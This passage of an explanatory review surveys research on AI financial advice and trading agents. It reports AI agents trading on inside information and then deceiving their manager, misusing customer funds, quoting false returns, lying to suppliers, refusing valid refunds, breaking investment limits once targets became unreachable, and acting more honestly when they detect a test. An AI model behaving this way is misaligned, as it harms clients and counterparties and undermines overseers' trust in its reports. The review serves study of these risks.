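| $25,000 (5%) | 94 | 82 |
| $30,000 (6%) | 87 | 79 |

The order of returns matters as well as the average. If the 30% fall came in the twentieth year rather than the first, the retiree who takes out $25,000 would run short at 91 instead of 82. An early fall does more damage because the retiree has to keep selling investments at low prices, and the money they take out can't benefit from any recovery.

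In the simulation by Choukhmane and colleagues, more than 98% of the withdrawals GPT-5.2 recommended were 4% of savings or less. Withdrawing so little protects people from running out of money but can also make them live more frugally than necessary. With $500,000 in savings, withdrawing 4% instead of 5% means spending $5,000 less a year.

Experts disagree about whether a 4% withdrawal rate is too cautious. In the economic model that Choukhmane and colleagues use for comparison, almost nobody withdraws less than 4%, because the model assumes that people want to use their savings during their lifetime and that they also have Social Security, the US state pension. *Risk Measures for DC Pension Plan Decumulation* (2025) cites research suggesting that the safe rate may be much lower than 4%, and recommends adjusting withdrawals as returns come in. The right rate depends heavily on the retiree's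 other income, because running out of savings is less dangerous for someone whose state pension covers rent and food. GPT-5.2's recommendations were less concentrated at or below 4% when Choukhmane and colleagues gave it full financial details and told it to act as a professional trained in lifetime planning, which an ordinary user is unlikely to do.

### Whether people notice bad advice

Scoring an AI's answer doesn't measure whether people will act on it, or how much they will lose if they do. *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making* (Greubel, Guhling and Herweg, 2026) reports an online experiment on whether people act on AI advice. Participants chose between two funds that tracked the same index but charged different fees.

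The better fund depended on how much the person invested. Suppose fund A charges $1 for each purchase and takes 5% of the final value, while fund B charges $4 and takes 2%. Before any growth, a $50 payment is worth $46.55 after fees in fund A and $45.08 in fund B. A $200 payment is worth $189.05 in A and $192.08 in B. Both funds follow the same index, so A is better for the $50 payment and B for the $200 payment, whatever the market does.

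Some participants could discuss the choice with a chatbot based on GPT-5 mini, which had secret instructions to promote one of the funds, chosen at random. Compared with no advice, the share of people choosing the better fund was 23.6 percentage points higher when the chatbot promoted that fund and 29.3 points lower when it promoted the worse one. A chatbot that was right half the time would therefore leave people slightly worse off than no advice, and it would have to be right about 55% of the time to break even.

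Telling participants that the chatbot came from a bank with a financial interest in their choice did not noticeably weaken its influence. The bank's chatbot was more persuasive than human advisers who earned a commission, by 9.9 points when promoting the better fund and 13.6 points when promoting the worse one. These advisers were ordinary participants. Professional financial advisers did better but were still less persuasive than the chatbot. Greubel and colleagues tentatively attribute the gap to the chatbot's more persuasive arguments, but GPT-5 mini rated the persuasiveness of the conversations, including its own.

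AI advice doesn't always change what people do. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026) describes an experiment in which 572 people decided how much of a possible £97 lottery prize to give to charity, after talking to ChatGPT-5.5, another person or nobody. They preferred the AI's advice to a human's, but neither changed their decisions. People probably have their own view of how much to give to charity, whereas few can work out which combination of fees is cheaper. If so, they are easiest to mislead on the questions where they most need help.

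An AI adviser's pleasant manner can also keep people from noticing that its advice is poor. In *Are Generative AI Agents Effective Personalized Financial Advisors?* (Takayanagi, Izumi and colleagues, 2025), 64 people played investors with particular needs and discussed companies with an LLM adviser. Participants were more satisfied with an extroverted adviser than with a conscientious one, and felt more emotional trust in it, though its advice was worse. The study was small, and participants did not risk their own savings.

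Chatbots may gain more trust by quietly agreeing with users than by openly flattering them. In *Be Friendly, Not Friends* (Sun, 2025), a study of 224 people that was not about finance, trust fell when a chatbot both complimented users and changed its position to match theirs. Trust rose when a chatbot with a neutral tone changed its position in the same way, which suggests that quiet agreement is harder to recognise. *The Price of Agreement* (Zhao, Balagopalan and colleagues, 2026) tested for such agreement in financial tasks. The models usually did fairly well when a user contradicted a correct answer, but most failed when given information about the user's preferences that pointed to a wrong one. A saver who has told a chatbot that they love technology shares may therefore get worse answers about how many to own.

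### Who would let AI act, and who might benefit

The FCA's *AI Consumer Research* reports a survey of 5,026 UK adults with bank accounts in April 2026. Each person read about one use of AI, such as switching accounts or investing, in three versions with increasing autonomy. These percentages would definitely or probably use it:

| Group | AI recommends | AI acts after asking each time | AI acts alone within set goals |
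|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 36% | 30% | 20% |
| People asked about saving and investing | 34% | 28% | 20% |
| Household income under £15,000 | 25% | 21% | 14% |
| Financially vulnerable people | 46% | 35% | 28% |

The FCA estimates that the 20% represents 11 million adults. What people say they would do doesn't reliably predict what they will do with a real product, and most current users are more careful than one might expect from these figures. Among people who had used AI to shop for a product, 62% to 80% compared its advice with other sources and only 14% to 25% reported following it, depending on the product.

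The FCA commissioned the survey for *The Mills Review* (Mills, 2026), which argues that AI could help people who now go without advice. Only 9% of UK adults get financial advice in a year. Among UK adults with at least £10,000 to invest, 61% keep three-quarters or more of it in cash. An AI agent could compare products all year and move money within limits the customer has set. Mills thinks the greatest benefit is that people could get good results without a good understanding of finance or constant attention to it.

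This is a forecast, and Mills does not measure whether anyone has become better off. The simulation by Choukhmane and colleagues supports part of the case, since GPT-5.2's advice would move many people from cash into diversified funds, but it assumes they follow the advice for life. Some of the people who might gain most may never use AI advice, since those on the lowest incomes were the least willing to. Mills also warns of a two-tier market in which people who pay for better AI get better advice. Only 11% of AI users pay now. The review recommends a publicly backed AI service to help people with their finances.

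People who use AI may expect more protection than they have. In the FCA survey, only 40% of people knew that they had no formal route to complain if a general-purpose chatbot's investment advice went wrong. Among those already using AI for their finances, 41% believed in at least one protection that doesn't exist.

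## Controlled tests of AI agents that trade or run company finances

Unlike a live contest such as Alpha Arena, a controlled test can put a model in the same invented situation hundreds of times and change one detail, such as a profit target. Nobody loses real money, and the researchers can read everything the agent wrote.

The results of these tests mean little without the instructions the agent was given, because an agent that breaks a rule after being told to win at any cost is less surprising than one that breaks it unprompted.

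### Trading on inside information

In 2023 Jérémy Scheurer, Mikita Balesni and Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, had GPT-4 play an AI investment manager at an invented firm that needed better results. The firm had told the agent it did not approve of insider trading. The agent then received a tip about an unannounced merger. Nobody told it to lie, but it bought the shares and left the tip out of its report to its manager. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (Shkolnikov, 2026) reports that how often GPT-4 made the trade depended heavily on whether its instructions encouraged or discouraged such behaviour.

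Onyame, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Collude*, reran the scenario on seven open-weight models, which anyone can download. The agent saw public advice to hold a share, along with the private tip. It chose whether to trade, wrote a report, and then answered a direct question about what it had known. The researchers combined four sets of instructions, from "ethical" to "ruthless", with five kinds of pressure, such as a high risk of getting caught. They ran each model 100 times on every combination, for a total of 14,000 runs across all models.

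The agents traded on the tip in 35.4% of runs. About nine in ten of the agents that traded hid the reason in their reports, and nearly all of the agents that hid it kept up the deception when the manager asked, so 31% of all runs ended in sustained deception. In one run, Llama-3.1-70B planned its denial in its written reasoning before sending it.

Sustained deception rose to 60% of runs under the ruthless instructions, compared with only about 9% under the ethical ones, even when the scenario added an existential threat. Splitting the job among three agents made the results worse, with these teams trading on the tip in 68.2% of runs.

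Onyame and colleagues also trained the models on general examples of honesty unrelated to trading, which reduced sustained deception by single agents from 31% to 16%. A second round of training reduced it to 6%.

All seven models date from 2024 or 2025 and are far behind today's best, so these rates are weak evidence of how the models a bank would buy now would behave. Shkolnikov tested two newer open-weight models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B, by measuring the probability each gave to admitting or denying that it had received the tip. Gemma's lean towards denial was 33 percentage points greater when the manager didn't already know about the tip, and Qwen's was 13 points greater. This suggests that the chance of fooling the manager affected the answer. But when the question was worded negatively, the effect shrank to 8 points for Gemma and 1 for Qwen.

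### Using customers' money

Insider trading mostly harms people outside the firm, but in *Chat Bankman-Fried*, Biancotti, Camassa and colleagues (2024) tested whether models would take money from the firm's own customers. The title refers to Sam Bankman-Fried, whose cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in 2022 after using customers' deposits to support a sister company. The researchers, who work at the Bank of Italy, had previously failed to reproduce GPT-4's insider trading.

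Researchers told each model to act as the chief executive of a financial institution in debt. The model could misuse customers' assets to repay the debt. Some models were much more likely to do this than others, even before the researchers changed any incentives.

Economic theory predicts that an executive is more likely to take the money if they tolerate risk or expect a large profit, and less likely if regulation is strict. The models' choices changed as predicted in all three cases, but not when the researchers changed corporate governance, the company's own arrangements for supervising its managers. This is a problem for banks, which control their internal supervision but not the law. A bank can't assume that an agent will behave better because its instructions mention an audit committee.

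Nobody seems to have repeated this test on 2026 models. *When Helpful Agents Cause Financial Harm* (Ling, Han and Wang, 2026) provides the closest newer evidence. It tested eight models, including GPT-5.4, on 828 cases in finance, hiring and online sales. In one group of cases, the agent advised clients while its employer was behind on a sales target. When the target was the only pressure, seven of the eight models never recommended a product riskier than the client had said they would accept.

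The models did worse when a client mentioned that a competitor offered a higher return. They could give their own product's true past return or falsely match the competitor's figure. The eight models gave a false figure in 31% to 71% of cases without being asked to lie, but seven of them almost never did so when a user explicitly asked for the false figure.

### Running a vending machine for a year

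*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) tested whether AI agents could keep a simple business running for months. The agent started with $500 and a simulated vending machine that cost $2 a day to run. The agent could search the web, email suppliers, order goods, set prices and send a helper program to restock the machine.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, finishing with an average of $2,218 in cash and stock over five runs. The one person who tried the task finished with $844. But Claude's worst run ended with $476, and in at least one run it sold nothing. In its shortest run, it acted as though a delivery had arrived when it hadn't, failed to stock the machine and declared the business closed. When the $2 fee kept leaving its account, it tried to contact the FBI. These breakdowns had no clear connection with when the model's working memory filled up, so a larger memory might not have prevented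 them.

The current version, Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, lasts a simulated year and adds suppliers who overcharge or go out of business, late deliveries and customers who want refunds. The agent's instructions state that it will be "judged solely on" its bank account balance. The best models now work as steadily at the end of the year as at the beginning, but weaker ones still make expensive mistakes. According to Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits*, GPT-5.1 once paid a supplier before settling what it was buying, and the supplier turned out to have closed.

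As the models became more competent, their dishonesty became the bigger problem. The scores below and most of the details about the models' conduct come from Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026). The details about Claude Opus 5's conduct come from Inc. Russia.

| Model, September 2026 | Average final balance | Treatment of suppliers and customers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | Never lied |
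| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | Lied to suppliers, kept goods it had not paid for, sold stock it had promised to withdraw |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Invented cheaper offers to push prices down, ignored valid refund requests |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Lied to suppliers, hid duplicate deliveries, refused most refunds |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Lied to suppliers, refused refunds |

Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the model had the true figure in front of it or its reasoning shows that it made the number up, which excludes ordinary memory errors. In one run, Opus 5.5 was paying $1.35 for a can of soda but told another supplier that it paid $1.00, and that supplier matched the false price. On 1,000 cans, the lie would save $350 and raise the final balance just as good management would.

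GPT-6 Astra earned the most without lying, so an agent can do well without cheating, but the score doesn't penalise cheating. *AutoVend* (2026), which lists newer tests with online shops and a supermarket, notes that a final result reveals little about why an agent succeeded. A company that checked only the bank balance would prefer GPT-6 Sol to Claude Opus 5 and might not learn about the unpaid goods until a supplier complained.

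### Trading on false news

An agent that follows its instructions can also lose money by acting on false information. In *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, Wang and Saxena (2026) gave three models, GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash, a holding in one company and showed them a fake headline. All three sold everything. They did the same after reading the false press release that cut the technology company Emulex's market value by $2.2 billion in 16 minutes in 2000.

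The failure was to sell everything without checking the story. Selling on bad news isn't foolish in itself, and many people sold Emulex that day. Suppose an agent holds 1,000 shares for a client, worth $50 each, sells them at $40 because of a hoax, and the price returns to $50 an hour later. The client has lost $10,000, and would have lost nothing if the agent had never seen the headline.

Wang and Saxena also reviewed 15 trading agents designed by academics. None of the 15 papers describes an agent that both traces a report to its source and confirms it elsewhere before trading. None describes a way to halt trading without waiting for the language model to respond. Seven projects had released their code, but none of the releases enforced a limit on losses or position size independently of the model. Four of the releases lacked a component that their paper or documentation described.

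None of the seven research code releases can carry out orders as published, so these gaps matter only if someone connects the code to a broker. That is quite possible, since the most popular design has more than 100,000 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub. The ratings also involve a lot of judgement. When Wang and Saxena had a language model rate the same designs, it disagreed with the human experts on 53% of the individual judgements.

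The profits that such papers report deserve equal caution. Xia and colleagues examined 80 studies of trading systems and found that only 47 explicitly included trading costs. Only 50 split their data properly by date, which prevents a system from learning from the period it is supposed to predict. An LLM tested on 2023 prices, for example, may have been trained on text about what happened that year.

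### Chasing losses

Lee, Shin and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?*, tested whether models chase their losses on a simulated slot machine. Each bet had a 30% chance of paying three times the amount staked, so each dollar bet returned 90 cents on average. The model started with $100 and could stop at any time. In half the games it had to bet $10 each time, and in the other half it could choose any amount from $5 to $100.

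The six models went bankrupt in 0% to 3.1% of games with fixed bets and in 5% to 72% of games when they could choose the amount. When they could choose, they increased the share of their remaining money that they bet by an average of 58% after a loss. With fixed bets, that share rose automatically by 10%, because $10 is a larger share of $90 than of $100.

Larger bets bankrupt a player faster, so Lee and colleagues also gave Llama-3.1-8B different amounts of freedom under similar limits:

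| Betting rule | Games that ended in bankruptcy |
|---|---|
| Bet $70 every round | 2% |
| Choose a bet of up to $70 once and keep it | 5% |
| Choose again every round, up to $70 | 85% |
| Choose again every round, up to the whole $100 | 80% |

The damage came from letting the model reconsider its bet after each result. Part of the gap arose because, in similar runs with a fixed bet, Llama often declined to play at all and so couldn't go bankrupt.

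In a second game, with three losing gambles and a safe exit, asking the models to set their own profit goal also raised the bankruptcy rate, from about 19% to 36%. In nearly half of these games, the model raised its goal while playing, so the goal no longer served as a stopping point. Instructing the models to maximise their reward did not increase bankruptcies in this game.

All six models are now old, and two of them are small. A slot machine also differs from the share market, where prices can recover and holding on after a loss may be sensible. Some versions of the slot-machine game didn't give the model the odds, so trying a few bets was a reasonable way to learn them. But many trading agents have the same freedom to change the size of a position after every loss.

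### Targets that no permitted trade can meet

Ling and colleagues tested a more ordinary financial rule, a limit on how much of a fund the agent could put into one risky investment. Suppose the limit is 20%, and the expected annual return is 15% on the risky investment and 5% on everything else. The fund's highest expected return within the limit is then 7%. If the manager asks for 8%, the agent has to either break the limit by putting 30% into the risky investment or admit that it can't meet the target.

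The agents managed a simulated fund for 30 periods and could remember earlier periods. Their return target rose every ten periods, and after the first rise they could no longer meet it without breaking the limit. The target stayed at its starting level in a comparison group. The first column of figures below comes from a separate set of one-off decisions, in which the agent had a return target but nobody asked it to break the limit.

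| Model | One-off decisions that broke the limit | Periods 1–10 | Periods 11–20 | Periods 21–30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 2% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| GLM-5 | 2% | 0% | 90% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6% | 0% | 20% | 45% |
| Qwen3-Max | 19% | 0% | 100% | 60% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 31% | 0% | 90% | 77% |
| o3-mini | 55% | 0% | 100% | 93% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 92% | 0% | 100% | 97% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 94% | 0% | 100% | 100% |

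The comparison group never broke the limit. GPT-5.4 and GLM-5 looked almost perfectly safe in one-off decisions but broke the limit in nearly every trade once the target was out of reach. A bank that tested them only on single decisions would have had no warning. All eight models refused every time a user openly asked them to exceed the limit in a one-off decision, so a test consisting only of improper requests would also have missed the problem.

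The models did not treat every rule this way. In a similar test on wages, the agent eventually had a cost target it could meet only by paying less than the legal minimum. GPT-5.4, GLM-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash never underpaid, while the other five models sometimes or always did. These three models may treat a wage law as more serious than a fund's investment limit, but the experiment can't establish that.

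The paper includes the full instructions for a wage case but not for the portfolio test, so it is hard to judge how easily an agent could have reported that the target was impossible. The percentages also exclude decisions in which the agent took no action.

### Do the instructions invite the misconduct?

Shkolnikov objects that in experiments like the insider-trading test, researchers give the model a role and a motive, then treat the resulting deception as the model's own idea. A machine could flip one coin to decide whether to trade on inside information and another to decide whether to admit it. It would trade and hide it a quarter of the time, although it has no intentions.

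Shkolnikov's own experiments partly support the objection. Some versions of the prompt gave Gemma and Qwen a motive for hiding the tip, because the firm would reverse the trade if it found out. Other versions also explained how to hide it. Adding these instructions increased the preference for concealment by another 48 percentage points for Gemma and 24 for Qwen, so the motive alone was far from enough to produce the same behaviour.

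But companies also give their agents roles and motives. Telling an agent to hit a profit target is much like what the researchers did, and a false report misleads a manager regardless of where the agent's motive came from. The role alone also doesn't explain the violations in the position-limit test. Agents in the comparison group had the same job and the same limit, and they obeyed the limit as long as the target was achievable. Raising the target caused the violations, even though nobody had asked for them.

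The objection applies more strongly to the exact percentages. The 31% rate of sustained deception is an average over instructions that Onyame and colleagues chose, including ruthless ones that few banks would write, so it is not the probability that a bank's agent will lie.

### When a model recognises the test

The newest models often detect that a situation is artificial. 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 identified its test as Vending-Bench 2 and recalled details from a paper about it. The model judged that a supplier's closure might be a trap and that customers' complaints might be exam questions. It placed only small orders, missed the wholesale discounts and finished 12th. Its poor score may therefore understate how well it would run a real shop.

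A model that recognises a test can also look more honest than it is. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added a line to a task outside finance, telling the model that the task was part of a benchmark measuring its behaviour. Fable 5.2's rate of cheating fell from 34% to 7%, while the slightly older Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. peralice calls this quick experiment very tentative. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Anthropic linked signs of test awareness to a choice in 43% of its audit transcripts for a related model, Mythos 5.2, but offered little estimate of how the model's behaviour changed.

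Andon Labs accepts that the models in its tests knew they were in a simulation. According to Inc. Russia, its co-founder Lukas Petersson says people can usually tell a game from real life, but nobody has shown that current models can. His argument is a good reason not to ignore the lies, but it doesn't show that the same models would lie to real suppliers. A model may lie more than it would in reality if it thinks it is playing a business game, or less if it thinks someone is grading its honesty.

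Some tests have less of this problem. *A Push Down the Mountain* (2026) had a model act as a trader in a scenario based on a real legal case. In more than 120,000 replies, the model never mentioned the lawsuit, a court, a settlement or any year after 2013. It might have recognised the case without saying so, but signals in its internal activity related to allegations and regulation varied with each day's request, not with the legal case.

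Tests in real businesses avoid most of the difficulty of judging whether results from simulations apply elsewhere. Project Vend's agent gave away discounts in a shop with real customers, so at least some of the weaknesses seen in simulations also occur outside them. In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, models now invent and run their own businesses. One of these, a same-day printer of funeral programmes, had made two sales and lost $503.

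## Simulated markets: herding, runs and shared errors

Some harm appears only when many AI agents trade together, so researchers fill an artificial market with them, run it many times and vary what the agents know.

Agents that share data or models can all make the same mistake at once, causing harm together without imitating one another or learning to collude. A study that finds little herding therefore has not ruled out correlated behaviour.

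### Why adding more agents doesn't remove a shared error

In a large crowd, mistakes often cancel out. If one trader overestimates a share's value and another underestimates it, their average may be about right. But this works only to the extent that the mistakes are independent.

*Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (Ross, So and colleagues, 2026) applies a standard formula to this problem. Suppose each of N agents makes an error with variance σ², a measure of how widely the errors spread. The errors of any two agents have correlation ρ, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they always move together.

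The variance of the agents' total error is the sum of N individual variances, each equal to σ², and N(N − 1) shared terms, one for each agent paired with each other agent, each equal to ρσ². To get the variance of the average, divide by N²:

variance of the average error = [Nσ² + N(N − 1)ρσ²] / N² = (1 − ρ)σ²/N + ρσ²

The first term shrinks towards zero as the number of agents, N, grows. The second term doesn't contain N, so adding agents doesn't reduce it.

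Ross and colleagues measured a variance of 0.021 for a single model and a floor of 0.010, which implies a correlation of about 0.48. With those values, the formula gives:

| Number of agents | Variance of the average error | The same, if errors were independent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0210 | 0.0210 |
| 2 | 0.0155 | 0.0105 |
| 10 | 0.0111 | 0.0021 |
| 100 | 0.0101 | 0.0002 |
| A million | 0.0100 | Almost 0 |

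A million correlated agents are only slightly better than two independent ones. The typical error (the square root of the variance) falls by at most 31%, however many agents join.

To get these values, the researchers gave seven LLMs 64 invented trading situations that varied in the gap between price and fair value, the recent price trend, the volatility and the views of analysts. For each model, they worked out how strongly its trades responded to that gap and treated whatever the gap didn't explain as error. Across all 21 pairs of models, the errors were more correlated in pairs that scored better on general tests of ability. Whether the same company had made both models had no clear effect.

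If that is right, a regulator could not rely on agents acting differently just because firms use different suppliers. But there is little evidence on suppliers, since probably only three of the 21 pairs matched two models from the same company. The link with ability is also based on only seven models, each of which appears in six of the pairs.

The researchers' measure of shared error includes behavior that may be sensible, such as every model buying a little more when analysts are optimistic. They also averaged five answers from each model before comparing the models. Averaging removes much of each model's randomness, so the similarity between individual trades would probably be lower than 0.48.

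### True and false information in the same market

Ross and colleagues next built a simulated market for a single share, in which orders moved the price. The share's fair value started at $100, rose to $120 a third of the way through and dropped to $90 in the final third. Copies of one LLM traded alongside "noise traders", programs that bought and sold at random. The LLM agents could see recent prices and an estimate of the fair value.

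With all three models tested, the price stayed closer to fair value as LLMs replaced more of the noise traders. With no noise traders left, the remaining gap between price and fair value averaged about $1.33 for Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, $1.69 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and $2.10 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Sonnet was the most capable of the three on general tests but corrected the price least, because it placed the smallest orders for a given gap. Acting alike did no harm here because the agents were all pushing the price toward fair value.

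The researchers then gave every agent eight comments in every round, all claiming that the fair-value estimate was 25% to 30% too high. Suppose the true value has just jumped to $120 and the price is still $100. An agent that relies on the estimate buys, but one that accepts the comments values the share at between $84 and $96, so it sells and pushes the price further below $120.

With ordinary, mixed comments, every order from the LLMs moved the price towards fair value. With the false comments, only 68% of orders from Gemini 2.0 Flash, 54% from Haiku and 42% from Sonnet did so. When LLMs replaced all the noise traders, the average gap between price and fair value was five to seven times as large as in a market of noise traders alone.

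The experiment's design contributed heavily to this reversal. The comments also instructed the agents to trade on the lower value, so some agents may have been following instructions. The agents had no other source to check, and the false comments never stopped. The researchers ran each version only three times, compared with five in the earlier experiment, and never put different LLMs in the same market. The five-to-sevenfold figure is therefore a poor guide to the size of a real hoax's effect. The direction of the effect is more believable, particularly because the three newer models that Wang and Saxena tested all sold their entire holding after reading one fake headline.

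Sonnet traded in the wrong direction most often. This fits the paper's argument that better models can make a market riskier, but three models are too few to establish that.

### Following the crowd

Hansen and Lee (2025), two Federal Reserve economists, tested directly for herding in *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*. They repeated an experiment that Cipriani and Guarino published in 2009, but replaced its 32 London finance professionals with four LLMs from 2024 and 2025.

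In the experiment, an asset is worth 0 or 100 with equal probability. Each of eight traders gets a private clue that is right 70% of the time. They trade one after another at a price that starts at 50, and everyone sees the earlier trades.

In one version, the price fully reflects what each trade reveals. The price rises to 70 after the first trader buys. If the second trader's clue is bad, it cancels out the first trader's presumably good clue, so the asset is worth 50 on average and the second trader should sell. If the second trader's clue is good, the asset is worth about 84 on average and they should buy. Traders in this version always do best by following their own clues, and herding loses money on average.

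In the other version, herding is profitable. The computer sets the price as if there were probably no news, so the price moves slowly, but the traders know there is news. After two purchases, the price is only about 58, while the asset is worth about 69 on average even to a trader with a bad clue. That trader should therefore ignore the clue and buy.

Each trader stated in advance what they would do with either clue, which gave these results:

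| Decision | Professionals, fast price | LLMs, fast price | Professionals, slow price | LLMs, slow price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the clue, good or bad | 46% | 61% | 51% | 97% |
| Follow one clue, don't trade on the other | 20% | 29% | 20% | 3% |
| Make the same trade whatever the clue | 19% | 9% | 12% | 0% |
| Don't trade, whatever the clue | 12% | 0% | 17% | 0% |

The third row includes more than herding, because a trader who ignores the clue may be trading against the crowd instead of following it. The LLMs' 9% was all trading against the crowd, so they never herded in either version. The professionals did some of both, so they herded more than the LLMs, but the published figures don't show exactly how much more.

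The LLMs acted independently partly because they failed to use the information in earlier trades. In about 63% of their written explanations, they valued the asset using only their own clue. In one case, the price had fallen to 15.52 after a series of sales. An agent with a bad clue calculated that the asset was worth 30 and bought it, though the earlier sales were strong evidence that it was worth nothing. A model that drew better conclusions from others' trades might herd more.

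Hansen and Lee also told the models to act as profit-maximising professionals or perfectly rational agents, which made little difference. The models did herd when told outright that following the crowd was the best choice at that moment. With this instruction and the slow price, they herded in 47% of decisions on average, and their expected profit rose from 3.8 to 15.0 per trade. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 herded in 75% of decisions, while Amazon's Nova Pro never did.

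The experiment did not find that an ordinary profit target makes LLMs herd, although the paper's abstract could give that impression by describing the successful instruction as guidance to make "profit-maximizing decisions". A bank could not copy this instruction, because in a real market nobody knows when following the crowd will be profitable.

Another change caused a shared error without any herding. The original clues were white for good and blue for bad. When the researchers made red mean good and green mean bad, against the usual convention, Claude 3.5 Sonnet bought on every bad clue and sold on every good one. The newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet traded much as before. Many funds using the older model could all have made the same wrong trades without watching each other.

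### Withdrawing from a sound fund

In a run, investors withdraw their money because they fear that others will do so first. *Ex Machina*, a European Central Bank working paper by Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, uses two kinds of AI agent to simulate a run on an investment fund.

The fund has 50 investors with one share each. Thirty of them can withdraw now and receive 1, or wait for a later payment. The other 20 always wait. To raise cash quickly, the fund has to sell assets at a discount, so each withdrawal of 1 uses up assets worth 1.25. If W investors withdraw, each one who waits receives:

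payment = 2θ × (50 − 1.25W) / (50 − W)

Here θ is the strength of the fund's investments, on a scale from 0 to 1. When θ is 0.6, an investor who waits gets 1.2 if nobody withdraws, 1.0 if 20 others do and 0.79 if all 29 others do. Waiting is then better only if fewer than 20 others withdraw. Withdrawing is always better when θ is below 0.5, and waiting is always better when θ is above about 0.77. Between those values, the better choice depends on how many others withdraw.

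The first kind of agent used Q-learning, a simple method of learning from trial and reward. The agent keeps a score for each choice and updates it after seeing the result:

new score = 0.9 × old score + 0.1 × latest payment

Early in training, the agent often tries choices at random. Later it nearly always picks the choice with the higher score. It never receives the formula for the payments.

At first these agents coordinated well, all withdrawing when θ was below about 0.56 and all waiting when it was higher. The researchers then made the later payment a gamble with the same average, in which the fund's investments paid their full return with probability θ and nothing otherwise. An investor who cares only about the average should behave as before, but the Q-learning agents now withdrew whenever θ was below about 0.85. Withdrawing when θ was above 0.77 was a mistake whatever the other agents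 did.

The update rule explains why. When θ is 0.8 and everyone waits, waiting earns 1.6 on average. If an agent's score for waiting is 1.6 and the fund then fails five times in a row, the score drops to 1.6 × 0.9⁵, or about 0.94, which is less than the certain 1 from withdrawing. The chance of five failures in a row is only about 1 in 3,000 at any given point, but training lasted 500,000 rounds. Once withdrawing has the higher score, the agent rarely tries waiting again, so the score for waiting rarely recovers from the bad luck.

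Researchers call this the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's remark that a cat burned by a hot stove will never sit on a cold one either. The effect is worse in a group because a failure simultaneously hurts every agent that waited. The agents therefore tend to learn the wrong lesson together, and each withdrawal makes waiting less rewarding for the rest.

Slower learning only postponed the problem. Making failures less severe helped more. When a failed fund paid 0.75 instead of nothing, with the average return unchanged, the point at which agents stopped withdrawing fell by about 0.2.

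The second kind of agent was an LLM, DeepSeek's R1. Its copies compared average payments correctly, so the risk of failure barely changed their decisions. But they disagreed in the middle range, even though all 30 had identical instructions. When θ was 0.55, some expected the rest to wait, so they waited too. Others withdrew because they assumed that half would withdraw or because they were preparing for the worst.

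This disagreement makes the outcome harder to predict, but it can also keep a run from spreading to every investor. If ten investors withdraw when θ is 0.6, those who wait still get about 1.13.

The copies reasoned more alike when each received its own slightly inaccurate estimate of θ instead of the true figure. They all expected the others to withdraw below some threshold, and their choices closely matched economic theory. Some of their explanations named the branch of game theory that deals with this problem, so the model may have recognised a textbook exercise from a neater description than investors get in a real run.

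Anand and colleagues attribute the contrast to the design of the two kinds of agent. But the LLM agents also received the payment formula, while the Q-learning agents had to learn the payments from experience. The experiment therefore can't separate the effects of design and better information. It also used only one LLM and repeated each test three times.

### Bubbles

In a bubble, an asset's price rises far above its value, usually because people expect to sell it for even more. Human traders often create bubbles in classic laboratory markets. Henning, Ojha and colleagues (2025) found in *LLM Trading* that LLMs in such a market generally kept the price near the asset's value. Two studies from April 2026 tested a wider range of models, and some of those models created enormous bubbles.

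Ouyang and Sui (2026), in *Dissecting AI Trading*, put 20 copies of a model in a market for 20 rounds. Each agent started with four shares and 100 in cash, which earned 5% a round. A share paid either 0.4 or 1.0 each round with equal probability, an average of 0.7. The fair price was therefore 14, at which the average payment gave the same 5% return as cash. It stayed at 14 throughout because the researchers bought back every share at a fixed value at the end.

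They tested 14 models this way. Taking the square root of their published measure of mispricing gives the typical distance between the market price and 14:

| Model | Typical distance from 14 |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 10.7 |
| GPT-4o Mini | 10.3 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 7.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 0.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 0.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.2 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.03 |

Llama 3.1 and its successor Llama 3.3 are the same size, yet one produced severe bubbles and the other almost none. A general claim about how "LLMs" trade is therefore likely to be wrong for some of them. All the models in the table are also much less capable than today's best.

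Across the models, agents tended to expect recent price rises to continue. They were also more likely to sell shares that had gained value than shares that had lost it, a habit common among human investors. During bubbles, agents often wrote in their private notes that the price was too high and that they planned to sell to a later buyer.

Ouyang and Sui shrank the bubbles by instructing every agent to pay less attention to price trends and more to fair value. The opposite instructions made the bubbles larger. Ouyang and Sui suggest that regulators could require instructions that reduce bubbles in commercial trading agents. But in their laboratory market, the fair value was always 14 and the agents had everything they needed to calculate it. In a real market, people disagree about fair value, and if a compulsory instruction were wrong, every agent would make the same error.

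Saxena, Pangallo and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Spirits*, used a market in which six agents only forecast the price. A computer then turned their forecasts into the actual price:

price = (average forecast + 3) / 1.05

The 3 is the average dividend and the 1.05 reflects an interest rate of 5%. If everyone forecasts the fair value of 60, the price is 60. If everyone forecasts 100, the price is about 98, so a badly mistaken forecast nearly comes true. Agents earned more for more accurate forecasts.

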